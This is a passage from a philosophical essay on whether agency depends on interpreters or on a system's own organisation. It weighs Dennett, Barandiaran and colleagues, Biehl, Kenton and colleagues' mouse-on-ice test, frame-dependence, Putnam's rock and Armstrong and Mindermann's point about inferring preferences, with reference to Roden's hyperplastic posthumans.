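The problem of plus and quus affects more than Brandom's theory. As with "horse" and "shmorse", many rules fit our past use of "agent", and only some of them count a hyperplastic being as an agent. If nothing determines which of these rules we follow, nothing makes Scylla's claim about the extension of "agent" true. Roden therefore can't rely too heavily on this problem without undermining the position he wants to keep open.

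### Whether a theory must explain the interpreter

Some properties can't be specified without saying whom they affect. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that don't harm people, so it makes little sense to ask whether such an amount is poisonous without saying to whom. But answering the question doesn't require a theory of how dogs evolved. Similarly, a theory on which agents are beings that somebody could recognise should specify what the interpreter can perceive, remember and calculate, and which concepts it has, but it doesn't have to explain how interpreters came to exist. Brandom took on that task because he wanted to explain thought itself by social norms, but Charybdis doesn't have to.

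She does have to describe the interpreter without relying on the notion of an agent. If a club's only rule is that its members are the people its members recognise, almost any membership fits the rule, including none. "Agents are whatever agents recognise as agents" has the same defect. If humans recognised only humans, and some posthumans recognised only one another, we could not use the definition to determine whether either group was wrong about the other.

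Dennett's account of real patterns may avoid this problem, because it counts a pattern as real if it has a short enough description, even if no interpreter finds it. Preferring short descriptions also seems to help in choosing between plus and quus. The rule for quus needs an extra clause about numbers from 57 upwards, which doesn't help to describe any of the girl's sums. Similarly, "people with tickets may enter" is shorter than the rule that mentions birthplaces.

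One difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. In a language that had a single word for quus and none for plus, plus would be the rule with the extra clause. Le reports that Negarestani doubts the authority of simplicity because a false theory can be simpler than the true one.

A more serious difficulty for Brandom is that an exception to a pattern isn't always a mistake. When Jupiter's gravity pulls a comet off its usual path, the comet hasn't done anything wrong. If the ticket-taker lets in a friend who has no ticket, this departs from the pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't make it a breach of duty. Dennett's account therefore doesn't supply the norms that Brandom needs.

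Charybdis may not need them, though, since her question is which things act, not which things answer for what they do. She could say that something acts if describing it in terms of aims captures a real pattern in its behaviour. She would have to specify what counts as pursuing an aim well, because Dennett's method predicts behaviour by working out what a rational agent *ought* to do. But she could state this as a fixed procedure, such as choosing whichever available move is most likely to achieve the aim. A computer could then make the predictions and check whether they shortened the description of the thing's behaviour. On this version, the frog has aims of its own, and agency does not require language.

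### If agents are whatever we call agents

If Charybdis can't describe the interpreter, Roden thinks she can say only that agents are the things we call agents, given our background practices. He calls such claims quietist because they offer no deeper theory. He thinks this one is useless for asking about futures without humans. It doesn't help other posthumanists either, because they dispute the limits of the human, and an appeal to human practices assumes where those limits lie.

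A defender of quietism can reply that our words also apply to times and places without us. Dinosaurs were animals, although nobody was there to call them that. Our practices determine what "animal" means, and dinosaurs fit that meaning. "Agent" could work the same way. A machine that mined asteroids for its own purposes ten thousand years after the last human died would still be an agent by our present standards.

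The defender can also point out that practices include ways of dealing with new cases. For example, people now say that companies make decisions and break promises, and lawyers have developed detailed rules about when a company is responsible for what it does. Somebody who met a strange being could look for similarities with familiar agents and argue about how much those similarities matter.

The defender can also ask what Roden means by "agent" when he wonders whether a hyperplastic being would be one. "Agent" is an ordinary word, and if its meaning doesn't come from our practices, Roden needs to say where it comes from. Scylla's answer might be that it comes from the hidden nature of the agents we know, but in his final position Roden claims no knowledge of such a nature.

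Quietism is least convincing when our practices don't settle whether something is an agent, as may happen with a hyperplastic being. A quietist would probably say that there is no fact about whether such a being acts until people extend the practice to cover it, and that in doing so they would be deciding the matter rather than discovering the answer. This is believable enough for a being that lives among us. But if the being appeared only after humans had died out, nobody would be left to decide, and the quietist would have to say that there was never any fact about whether it did anything.

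## Definitions that look to the system's own organisation

According to Charybdis, agency depends on interpreters, and according to quietism, it depends on our practices. It might instead depend on how a system works, so that an agent could never be noticed and still meet a condition that we can write down. Scylla would then include an account of what determines which unfamiliar things are agents, which would answer the Charybdis objection that nobody knows what an unrecognised agent would be.

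Several philosophers and scientists have proposed such conditions, but they disagree about which features of a system matter.

### Systems that keep themselves going

One such condition is functional autonomy, Roden's measure of how well a self-maintaining system uses its surroundings to keep going. Roden adds that an autonomous system also becomes useful to other things. A person loses some autonomy by developing arthritis in the back and gains some by getting fitter or learning a skill.

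This condition admits a fungus that spreads under a forest, taking sugar from the tree roots and supplying the trees with minerals, though few people would think of it as an agent. It more or less excludes a space probe that steers itself into a comet, however cleverly it steers, because the probe can neither repair nor refuel itself.

The condition is too loose. A candle flame also uses its surroundings to keep going, since it melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air as the hot gas rises. Anyone who wants to exclude flames has to say more about what self-maintenance is.

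### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) give a much more detailed account in *Defining Agency*. They complain that most definitions of agency rely on words such as "perception", "action" and "goal", which need explaining just as much. They start by describing an agent in terms they expect to be uncontroversial, as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they derive three conditions.

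*Individuality* requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, that observer would be an agent whose own boundary depended on another observer, and so on without end. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this argument, which resembles Roden's complaint that theories of interpretation leave the interpreter unexplained. A system avoids the regress if it draws its own boundary, as living cells do by producing their own membranes.

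*Asymmetry of interaction.* The system must be a source of activity. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Statistics about who influences whom don't settle the matter either, because somebody who dives off a cliff and somebody who falls off it move in almost the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions of its own interaction with the environment. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment and *Q* the conditions under which they interact:

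- d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* is some part of *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* treat the system and the environment alike. The asymmetry comes from the equation for Δ*p*, in which the system's own state changes some of the conditions during some period *T*. For example, when the diver's leg muscles contract, they change the conditions from standing on rock to free fall.

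*Normativity* requires that the interaction be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, but a cell can fail to keep its chemistry within the range it needs to survive. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it is not an action because it serves none of her norms.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

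| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The answers concern one interaction at a time. The same kitten is an agent when it chases a ball of wool.

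The full definition describes an organisation that would meet all three conditions. The system is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and supports at least one other. Any of them would tend to run down if cut off from the rest. The system is an agent if it also adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes.

The processes could be chemical, but they could also be patterns of activity in a brain, or social habits. A man's gambling habit, for example, might lead him to keep the friends and routines that sustain it. If the habit's parts depended on one another in the right way, it could itself be an agent, though hardly anyone would notice that it was one. Tomczyk uses the three conditions in *I Act Therefore I Live?* to argue that groups, and systems made up of humans and machines, can be autonomous agents.

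The definition excludes systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a robot that optimises whatever its designers specified. A honeybee that stings a bear and dies as a result is a harder case for the definition, because the sting does nothing to maintain the bee, yet most people would say that the bee acted. A defender could reply that the colony acted, or that the sting briefly maintained some pattern in the bee's nervous system, but neither reply is very natural.

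*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) objects that the conditions for agency still rely on notions such as perception, action and intentionality. This is less fair to the full definition, which mentions only processes, dependence and maintenance. But Barandiaran and colleagues admit that it is often up to the modeller whether something counts as a change in the conditions or as an ordinary influence, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that such conditions for agency hold only relative to a reference frame. Barandiaran and colleagues write that, ideally, one could apply the definition almost automatically to a set of equations with unlabelled variables to identify the system and its norms and determine whether it is an agent. They don't claim to have reached this point, so applying the definition still requires some interpretation.

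Charybdis might also point out that they chose their conditions to fit ordinary talk about agency, and so to fit agents that people recognise. They defend the conditions as sufficient partly because they find it very hard to conceive of a non-agent that meets all three. But conditions drawn from familiar cases can also cover unfamiliar ones, as the formula for water does.

### Primitive agency

The philosopher Tyler Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also defends a kind of agency more basic than that of beings who think. Another philosopher, Fermín Fulda, gives a reason to do so. If agency requires cognition, he argues, bacteria must be either automata or full-blown thinkers. Fulda thinks they are neither, because they are too adaptive to be automata but cannot respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinkers can. He therefore defines agency as a capacity to respond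 to affordances, the opportunities and dangers that an environment presents.

Primitive agency needs some limit, or every useful process in a living body would count as an action. A natural suggestion is that an action comes from the whole organism and not from a part of it. A bacterium would then be acting when it turns and swims towards sugar, even though someone watching through a microscope might take it for a drifting speck. A person's heartbeat would not be an action, although it helps keep her alive.

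The limit is hard to apply to the bacterium, because a biologist can explain its swimming by a molecular mechanism that natural selection favoured, and this mechanism is only part of the bacterium. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open a similar question about reflexes, which help an animal but may work independently of the rest of it.

### Agents inside a simple universe

The same laws of physics apply to a cubic metre of space whether or not it contains a person. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) asks how volumes of space that contain agents differ from those that don't. He models universes as multivariate Markov chains, which are sets of variables whose values at each step depend only on the values at the step before, possibly with some randomness. The Game of Life is an example.

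Biehl first needs a way to pick out things in such a universe. He proposes that a pattern spread over space and time is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. The idea is that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones, so anyone who sees the front half of a living rabbit can expect to find the back half. For a given way of dividing the pattern into parts, one calculates

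log [ *P*(whole pattern) / (*P*(part 1) × *P*(part 2) × …) ]

The pattern's score is the lowest value that any division gives, and the pattern is an entity if its score is above zero. Suppose a pattern has only two parts and each occurs with a probability of 1 in 100. If the parts were independent, the whole would occur with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the whole actually occurs with a probability of 1 in 200, it is 50 times as probable as it would be if the parts were independent, and its score is log₂ 50, or about 5.6.

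Testing whether a pattern meets Biehl's condition requires checking every way of dividing it, and a pattern with twenty parts can be divided in more than fifty trillion ways. Biehl accepts that the calculation isn't feasible for large systems without considerable approximation. A large pattern could therefore meet his condition exactly even though no observer with realistic resources could confirm it.

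Biehl then defines action and perception for these entities. Roughly, an entity acts when its surroundings alone do not determine what it does next, and it perceives differences in its surroundings that affect what it does next. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017), a shorter statement of the definitions, makes clear that an entity does not act merely by continuing to exist.

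These definitions admit an entity whose parts are far apart and not visibly connected, though most people would take the parts for several unrelated things. They exclude a combination of a cat and a pebble on Mars, because the pebble doesn't make the cat any more probable. A soap bubble is a harder case. Biehl counts it as an entity but not as an agent, since he thinks agents also pursue goals. But he doesn't define the pursuit of goals, which is the part of agency that *Scylla and Charybdis* most needs defined.

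### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that does deal with goals, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers cared less about price, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

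The rock also raises a problem for the proposal that something acts if describing it in terms of aims captures a real pattern in its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object to a related definition, on which an agent is a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly by mentioning a goal. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock may qualify as an agent because it blocks the pipe very well.

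Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The table shows what happens if an experimenter changes *p* or *q*.

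| *p* (reaches the chosen side) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it tries left | Chance of cheese if it tries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to the left if only one of the numbers changes as shown, and go back to the right if both change. A clockwork mouse that always runs to the right does as well as a real one under the original conditions, but it never switches.

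To apply the test, the experimenter has to intervene in several ways:

- She changes how the ice behaves or where the cheese tends to be, and keeps the change in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. A change in a single trial would tell her nothing, because the mouse would have no chance to adapt.
- She makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
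- She makes the mouse's choice ineffective, for example by carrying it to a random square whatever it chooses. If its choices still changed with the location of the cheese, they would not be changing for the sake of the cheese.

To be sure which things respond to which, she must also vary one thing at a time while holding everything else fixed, including the mouse's own rule for choosing. Strictly speaking, she needs infinitely many trials. The proof that the method finds all the agents and only agents assumes that agents always make the best available choice, but real mice do not always do this.

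These demands limit the test more than the definition. The definition concerns what a system *would* do, so a system too big or distant to experiment on could satisfy it. Nobody has to know beforehand who is making the decisions or what they want.

A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that when a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the training process is an agent but the finished system generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. People would probably miss this agent because they would be looking at the finished system. The same reasoning implies that a moth with completely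 fixed instincts would not be an agent, which people who think that moths act will find hard to accept, although the moth together with its evolution might be one.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more technical objection. The method depends on distinguishing ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, which determine how the ordinary ones depend on one another. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can therefore write essentially the same model with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent in only one version.

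### A being with nothing to maintain

Roden objected to his own earlier account on the grounds that a hyperplastic agent need not maintain any boundary, tolerance or operating range. The objection also applies to the 2009 definition if that definition derives a system's norms from the limits within which it can survive. A being with no fixed limits would seem to have no such norms to break.

Charybdis replies that once Roden had given up on language and shared norms, self-maintenance was his reason for calling things agents. If the hyperplastic being doesn't maintain itself either, he has lost that reason for calling it an agent, and he can't use it to show that our concept of agency is too narrow.

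This reply is strong but not quite decisive, because self-maintenance may not be the right condition for agency. The dying honeybee acts without maintaining itself, and so does a woman who gives up her place in a lifeboat. A being could likewise fail every test of self-maintenance and still be an agent for some other reason, but Roden would have to say what that reason is.

It is also doubtful that a hyperplastic being fails every such test. Roden ruled out only the kinds of self-maintenance we know from biology, and the being still has something to lose, since some changes would end its power to change. If it avoids those changes, it can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from itself. The 2009 definition requires processes that support one another, but not that the same processes last, so a network could replace all of its processes one by one and still meet the definition.

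The definition in *Discovering Agents* covers the case even more easily, because it doesn't mention maintenance. According to Roden's 2015 paper, a hyperplastic agent has an Agenda and makes the changes that serve it. Suppose it is about to delete its memories of milk, and the deletion would now destroy its plasticity. If it can find this out, it will keep the memories. It would therefore behave differently if its actions had different effects, so Kenton and colleagues would count it as an agent. The being would still meet this criterion even if an experimenter could never show that it did, which might happen because it could rebuild itself between trials and never settle into a habit.

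### Agency as a family resemblance

Every definition so far has awkward exceptions, and perhaps no feature is common to all agents. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden, 2018) reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's claim that "agent" and "action" express family-resemblance concepts, as Wittgenstein argued that "game" does. Chess, patience and football have no single feature in common that makes them games, but they resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family.

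Millgram's main evidence is that interesting claims about all actions turn out to have exceptions. For example, not every action makes progress towards an end point, and not every action consists of smaller steps. Walden replies that philosophers may not have found the common nature yet. One could answer that so many failures make success unlikely, but Walden thinks this argument undermines itself. If agents are so varied, we can infer little about the rest from failures with some of them. The argument is stronger for games, because people invented them and we can be fairly sure that they have no hidden nature.

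Millgram also has an argument that does not depend on past failures. He compares accounts of action to styles of computer programming. It would be silly to ask which style a program must have by its nature, because programmers keep inventing new ones. He thinks people are similar, since they can take up one specialised way of life after another, reprogramming themselves each time. Walden points out that this gives human agents a common nature, the ability to reprogram themselves. The same point applies to hyperplastic agents.

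Walden suggests that agency is an "essentially contested kind", like art. Its limits are never finally settled, because agents keep trying new ways to live and other people keep deciding whether to accept them. An object that no possible audience could recognise as art is not art, and Walden thinks a way of living depends on recognition too. Even a hermit must live in a way that a hypothetical spectator could recognise as a hermit's. This brings back Charybdis's view, at least for agents like us. It is less informative about bacteria, which don't choose a way of life.

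If agency is a family-resemblance concept, a hyperplastic agent might have nothing in common with a human and still count as an agent, because a series of partly altered beings connects the two. For example, four members of a family might have the features ABC, BCD, CDE and DEF. The first and last have no features in common, but each member shares two with the next.

But something with the features XYZ cannot belong to this family, however many members the family gains. The view requires an agent to resemble at least one member, so it cannot cover an agent that has none of the features by which anything counts as an agent. Not just any resemblance is enough, since a brick resembles a bricklayer in having mass. A series of small changes is not enough either, since one also connects a living man with his ashes. Someone has to specify which resemblances matter. A hyperplastic being that chooses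 its changes to serve an aim has one of the most important resemblances. If the being has no aims, doesn't maintain itself and would behave in the same way whatever its actions led to, the family-resemblance view gives Scylla no reason to call it an agent.

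## Whether agency depends on the describer, and whether everything then counts

On the family-resemblance view, somebody has to decide which resemblances make a thing an agent. Other definitions require similar decisions, such as which variables in a model to treat as mechanisms. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind, argue that nobody can avoid such decisions. They think a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices made before judging whether the system is an agent. If they are right, Scylla and Charybdis have both left the reference frame out of their question.

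### Four prior choices

Abel and colleagues start from the three-part 2009 definition but count four requirements, because they separate having a goal from adjusting behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each requirement depends on a choice.

- An agent needs a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which we can count as part of the person for some activities and not for others. Someone studying a program that learns through a neural network can likewise draw the boundary around the whole network or only around its last few layers. Some facts about the program, such as which way of behaving is best for it, change with the boundary.
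- An agent must be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall is not the source of its own fall when a wrecking ball hits it. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method finds agents only relative to the variables in a causal model, so a different choice of variables could make an agent disappear.
- An agent needs a goal. One could say that a broken thermostat has the goal of always setting the room to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals as meaningless, we need a principle, and Abel and colleagues think that the choice of principle is arbitrary.
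- An agent has to adapt. Suppose a program always gives the same response to the same input. It adapts if any change of output with input counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule that connects them.

The need to choose a boundary is only weak evidence that agency depends on the describer. The weight of a suitcase depends on whether we include the clothes in it, but that is a choice about which thing to weigh, and it doesn't make weight depend on the describer. Abel and colleagues recognise that boundaries may be a special case and reply that the other three requirements depend on choices too. But the last requirement allows a similar answer, because "adapts" has two meanings and under each of them there is a fact about whether the program adapts. The choice of goals is a more serious problem, because it is hard to see what would make the rock's goal meaningless apart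 from our finding it so.

Their conclusion is also broader than their evidence. They claim that in *some* cases two plausible sets of variables lead to different answers about the source of an action, and that *many* systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. Both claims could be true even if a tiger were an agent in every plausible frame.

Physicists also use reference frames. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but there are rules for converting one measurement into the other, and observers in every frame agree on some things, such as whether two trains collided. Abel and colleagues don't offer conversion rules for agency, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. Until someone supplies that definition, some things may still be agents in every frame worth using.

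### An observer who draws the borders

Samengo (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from physics in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. A goal-directed system gets to the same result from many starting points, as a football team tries to get the ball into the net from anywhere on the pitch. Many initial states lead to a few final ones, so the system's entropy, roughly a measure of how many states it might be in, goes down. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the starting point can't vanish and must have moved to something the observer has left out of the system.

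In Samengo's example, a gas is in two chambers with a small door between them. A demon, an idea from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, opens the door only to molecules coming from the right, so all the gas ends up on the left. If there are 100 molecules and we ask only which chamber each is in, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements at the start and one at the end. The gas has lost 100 bits of information, and an observer who looks only at the gas could say that it wants to shrink. But the demon has recorded where each molecule came from, so its memory now holds those 100 bits. The total entropy of the gas and the demon has not changed, so an observer who includes both finds no goal.

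Samengo concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs of observers and don't exist by themselves. Her example supports a weaker claim, because the observer chooses whether to talk about the gas alone but cannot choose whether its entropy falls. Samengo requires evidence that it does. Similarly, a single journey doesn't show that a car drives itself, because the car has to reach its destination from various places and in varying traffic. She also says that ascribing purposes carelessly leads to bad predictions. If the demon works only on weekdays, somebody who believes that the gas wants to shrink will wrongly expect it to shrink at weekends.

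But Samengo's standard for having a goal is very low. A cup of tea cools to room temperature however hot it was at first, and its entropy falls as it loses heat. By her standard, an observer can say that the tea aims at room temperature. Her account also faces the same regress as other theories of interpretation, because she regards observing goals as a goal-directed activity, so the observer would need an observer too. In our own case, she thinks this second observer must be in the same brain as the self, and she admits she can't complete the account.

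### Agency as something people grant

Samengo's account requires only one observer. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, instead draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things. They think researchers should ask when people start treating something as an agent, rather than look for a property inside it. They cite an experiment in which participants disagreed about whether ChatGPT was an agent.

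Timaite and Castelle describe agency along two dimensions, taken from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent may have a right or duty to behave that way and to give reasons for it. Timaite and Castelle think the concept of agency is meaningless without accountability. One of their tests for an AI program is whether you would give it a present and expect one in return. They also compare agency to a licence, such as the permission California granted to self-driving cars and later withdrew.

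This is a good description of how people come to hold someone responsible. As an account of what agency is, it makes Charybdis right by definition, because something nobody has noticed cannot have received a status from anyone. It also has trouble with mistakes. A man who kicks his car when it won't start is blaming it, and we want to say that the car did nothing wrong because it did nothing at all. Timaite and Castelle can say that his neighbours wouldn't agree with him, but his neighbours could all make the same mistake.

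They seem to accept this when they find that the language models of 2025 lack flexibility as well as accountability. Flexibility concerns what a system can do, and people can be mistaken about that. They also quote the view that not every entity can grant agency. On that view, someone must already have the standing to grant it, which leaves the first agents unexplained, as Brandom's theory did.

### What becomes of Scylla and Charybdis

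If agency is relative to a frame, it seems neither monster has to be wrong. A hyperplastic being could be an agent in one frame and not in another, just as a passenger can be moving relative to the platform and at rest relative to the train.

But this depends on which frames we allow. If we allow all of them, the rock is an agent, because in some frame it has the goal of convincing people that it is a rock. Scylla can then have any number of unrecognised agents, but they no longer differ from anything else. Charybdis's conclusion follows just as easily, since anyone can recognise a rock as an agent by adopting the right frame. If we allow only frames that people find useful, Charybdis is right by stipulation, and a being that no human can usefully describe is not an agent.

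If we allow some frames that people cannot use, Scylla and Charybdis have the same disagreement as before, but about frames. Scylla can say that a being is an agent in a frame too complicated for any human to find, and Charybdis can reply that a frame nobody could adopt shouldn't count.

Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing frames are defensible. They suggest that one could turn Dennett's intentional stance into such a principle by preferring frames with more power to predict or explain. This helps only if the principle excludes the rock, which some well-known arguments suggest is difficult.

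### A rock that runs every program

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam claimed that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A traffic light that cycles through its colours realises one. An open system is one affected by its surroundings, so every rock is an open system.

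A simple version of the argument uses an automaton that alternates between two states and passes through the sequence ABABABA. Over seven minutes, light, heat and gravity act on a rock on a beach a little differently at each moment, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we label all its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and all the others "B", the rock has gone through ABABABA. The same relabelling works for longer sequences, including the states of a chess program during a game.

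The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. *Computation implementation cognition* points out that such claims threaten the theory that the right computational organisation is enough for having a mind. If they were true, the theory would imply that the rock has a mind and that each human brain has infinitely many. Definitions of agency based on a system's organisation would face the same problem, because any rock would have any organisation under the right labels.

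Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that implementing an automaton requires much more than this, because an automaton's rules also cover what it would do in circumstances that never arise. A turnstile that unlocked when somebody inserted a coin would have stayed locked if nobody had. Putnam's labels cover only the states the rock was actually in. If a dog had sat on the rock in the third minute, the rock would have been in a state that has no label, and the construction doesn't specify what should have come next. ilearnspace's *Does a rock implement every Finite-State Automaton?* (2009), a set of notes on the paper, lists a second objection, that Putnam has to group unrelated physical states under one label.

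Chalmers also considers automata whose states have several components. To implement one with 20 components that can each take two values, a system must follow the automaton's rules from all 1,048,576 combined states, including those it never enters. Chalmers concludes that implementing a given automaton puts "a very strong constraint" on a system.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers that a weaker version of Putnam's result still poses a problem. Over a limited period, every open system passes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a particular program. It isn't odd for agency to depend on things that never happen, though it may seem odd for a system's present consciousness to do so. In *Discovering Agents*, the real mouse and the clockwork one differ only in what they would do under other conditions.

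Petroncini, in *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, objects to the rock example for a different reason. Engineers know which voltages in a processor stand for 0 and 1 before anyone runs a program, and they use the same rule for every program, but nobody can label the rock's states without already knowing the computation. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* adds that such a mapping only lists the steps of the computation. It is like the codebook that turned the shapes of a cloud into a game of chess.

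These replies deal with the rock example, but they don't guarantee that each system has only one correct description. The philosopher Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.

### When a machine can count as a reasoner

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, examine the same problem for beliefs. Their machines have a set of states, a set of possible inputs, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and input. To interpret a machine, we match each of its states with a belief, which consists of probabilities for various hypotheses. We also need a model of how the world would produce inputs under each hypothesis. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs always change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities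 on new evidence.

One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of signal, which we can call heads and tails, and stores only *d*, the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can interpret the machine as working out which of two biased coins is producing the signals. Suppose, for illustration, that one coin lands heads two times in three and the other one time in three, and that both are equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds on the first coin and each tail halves them, so the odds are always 2ᵈ to 1. Under this interpretation, when *d* is 3, it represents a probability of 8/9 for the first coin.

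But the interpretation would be just as consistent if the first coin landed heads three times in four and the second one time in four. The odds would then be 3ᵈ to 1, and at the same point the machine would give the first coin a probability of 27/28. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's internal workings cannot settle which consistent interpretation is correct, although its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might. The interpretation depends only on the machine, so the machine's beliefs can be consistent but completely wrong, and there may not even be a coin.

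But the person who chooses an interpretation can't choose whether it is consistent. Every machine has a trivial consistent interpretation, on which it has nothing to learn, and many machines have no other. For example, if a machine has finitely many states and might jump from any state to any other whatever the input, it has only the trivial interpretation, so it is not a reasoner in any interesting sense.

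Taken strictly, this result may exclude too much. Heat slightly disturbs every real device, so even an ordinary computer has a tiny chance of jumping from any of its states to any other. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning, but someone would then have to decide how good the approximation must be. Their theory also doesn't yet cover actions and goals.

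### The man who always takes the stairs

Goals are harder to identify than beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and tries to work out what the person wants. They describe the person by a reward *R*, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward into behaviour. A pair fits the person's behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward can fit, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

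For example, at least three pairs fit a man who always takes the stairs.

| Planner | Reward | What this suggests about him |
|---|---|---|
| picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for what he does, 0 for anything else | he wants to take the stairs |
| picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for what he does, 0 for anything else | he wants to do anything else and always gets it wrong |
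| does the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | he doesn't want anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find the right explanation by choosing the simplest. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits the man's behaviour also determines it, so a few extra instructions can turn a program for that pair into a program for any pair in the table. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

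Even a sensible account of what somebody wants has an equally simple opposite. A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and is systematically bad at losing. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts are longer than the pairs in the table, because they have to separate mistakes from preferences, for instance by specifying how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

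Chalmers's reply to Putnam doesn't help here, because the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation. Looking inside his head might help. In another example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself, and have judged from his confident manner that he will win and feel flattered. The calculation in her head would use the cards in the first case and Bob's manner in the second. But to tell which she used, we would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that is another problem of interpretation.

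People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that we share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They don't conclude that people have no preferences. For Scylla and Charybdis, giving the man the opposite reward is less of a problem than giving him none, because two people who disagree about whether he likes stairs still agree that he acts, while someone who thinks he wants nothing may not.

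### What a goal has to save

Measuring the length of descriptions can still exclude some empty goals. Suppose something makes 1,000 choices between left and right, and we already know the situation in which it makes each one. A list of the choices takes 1,000 bits. A reward that gives 1 to each choice actually made has to contain the same list, and the planner adds a few more bits, so this description saves nothing. But suppose a goal, such as a place on a map, takes 50 bits to specify, and a planner that finds the way there takes 100. If the two together produce all 1,000 choices, we need only 150 bits and save 850.

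A saving of this size is hardly ever luck. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of choices but fewer than 2¹⁵¹ descriptions of up to 150 bits, so fewer than one sequence in 10²⁵⁵ has a description that short. Even if the thing took 20 wrong turnings, we could list them at ten bits each and still save 650 bits.

On the same figures, a hyperplastic being would probably have to replace both its goal and its planner about every 150 choices to hide its goals. If it replaced them every 1,000 choices, each new pair would take 150 bits to specify and still save 850. Slower change would be enough only if its goals and planners took many more bits to specify.

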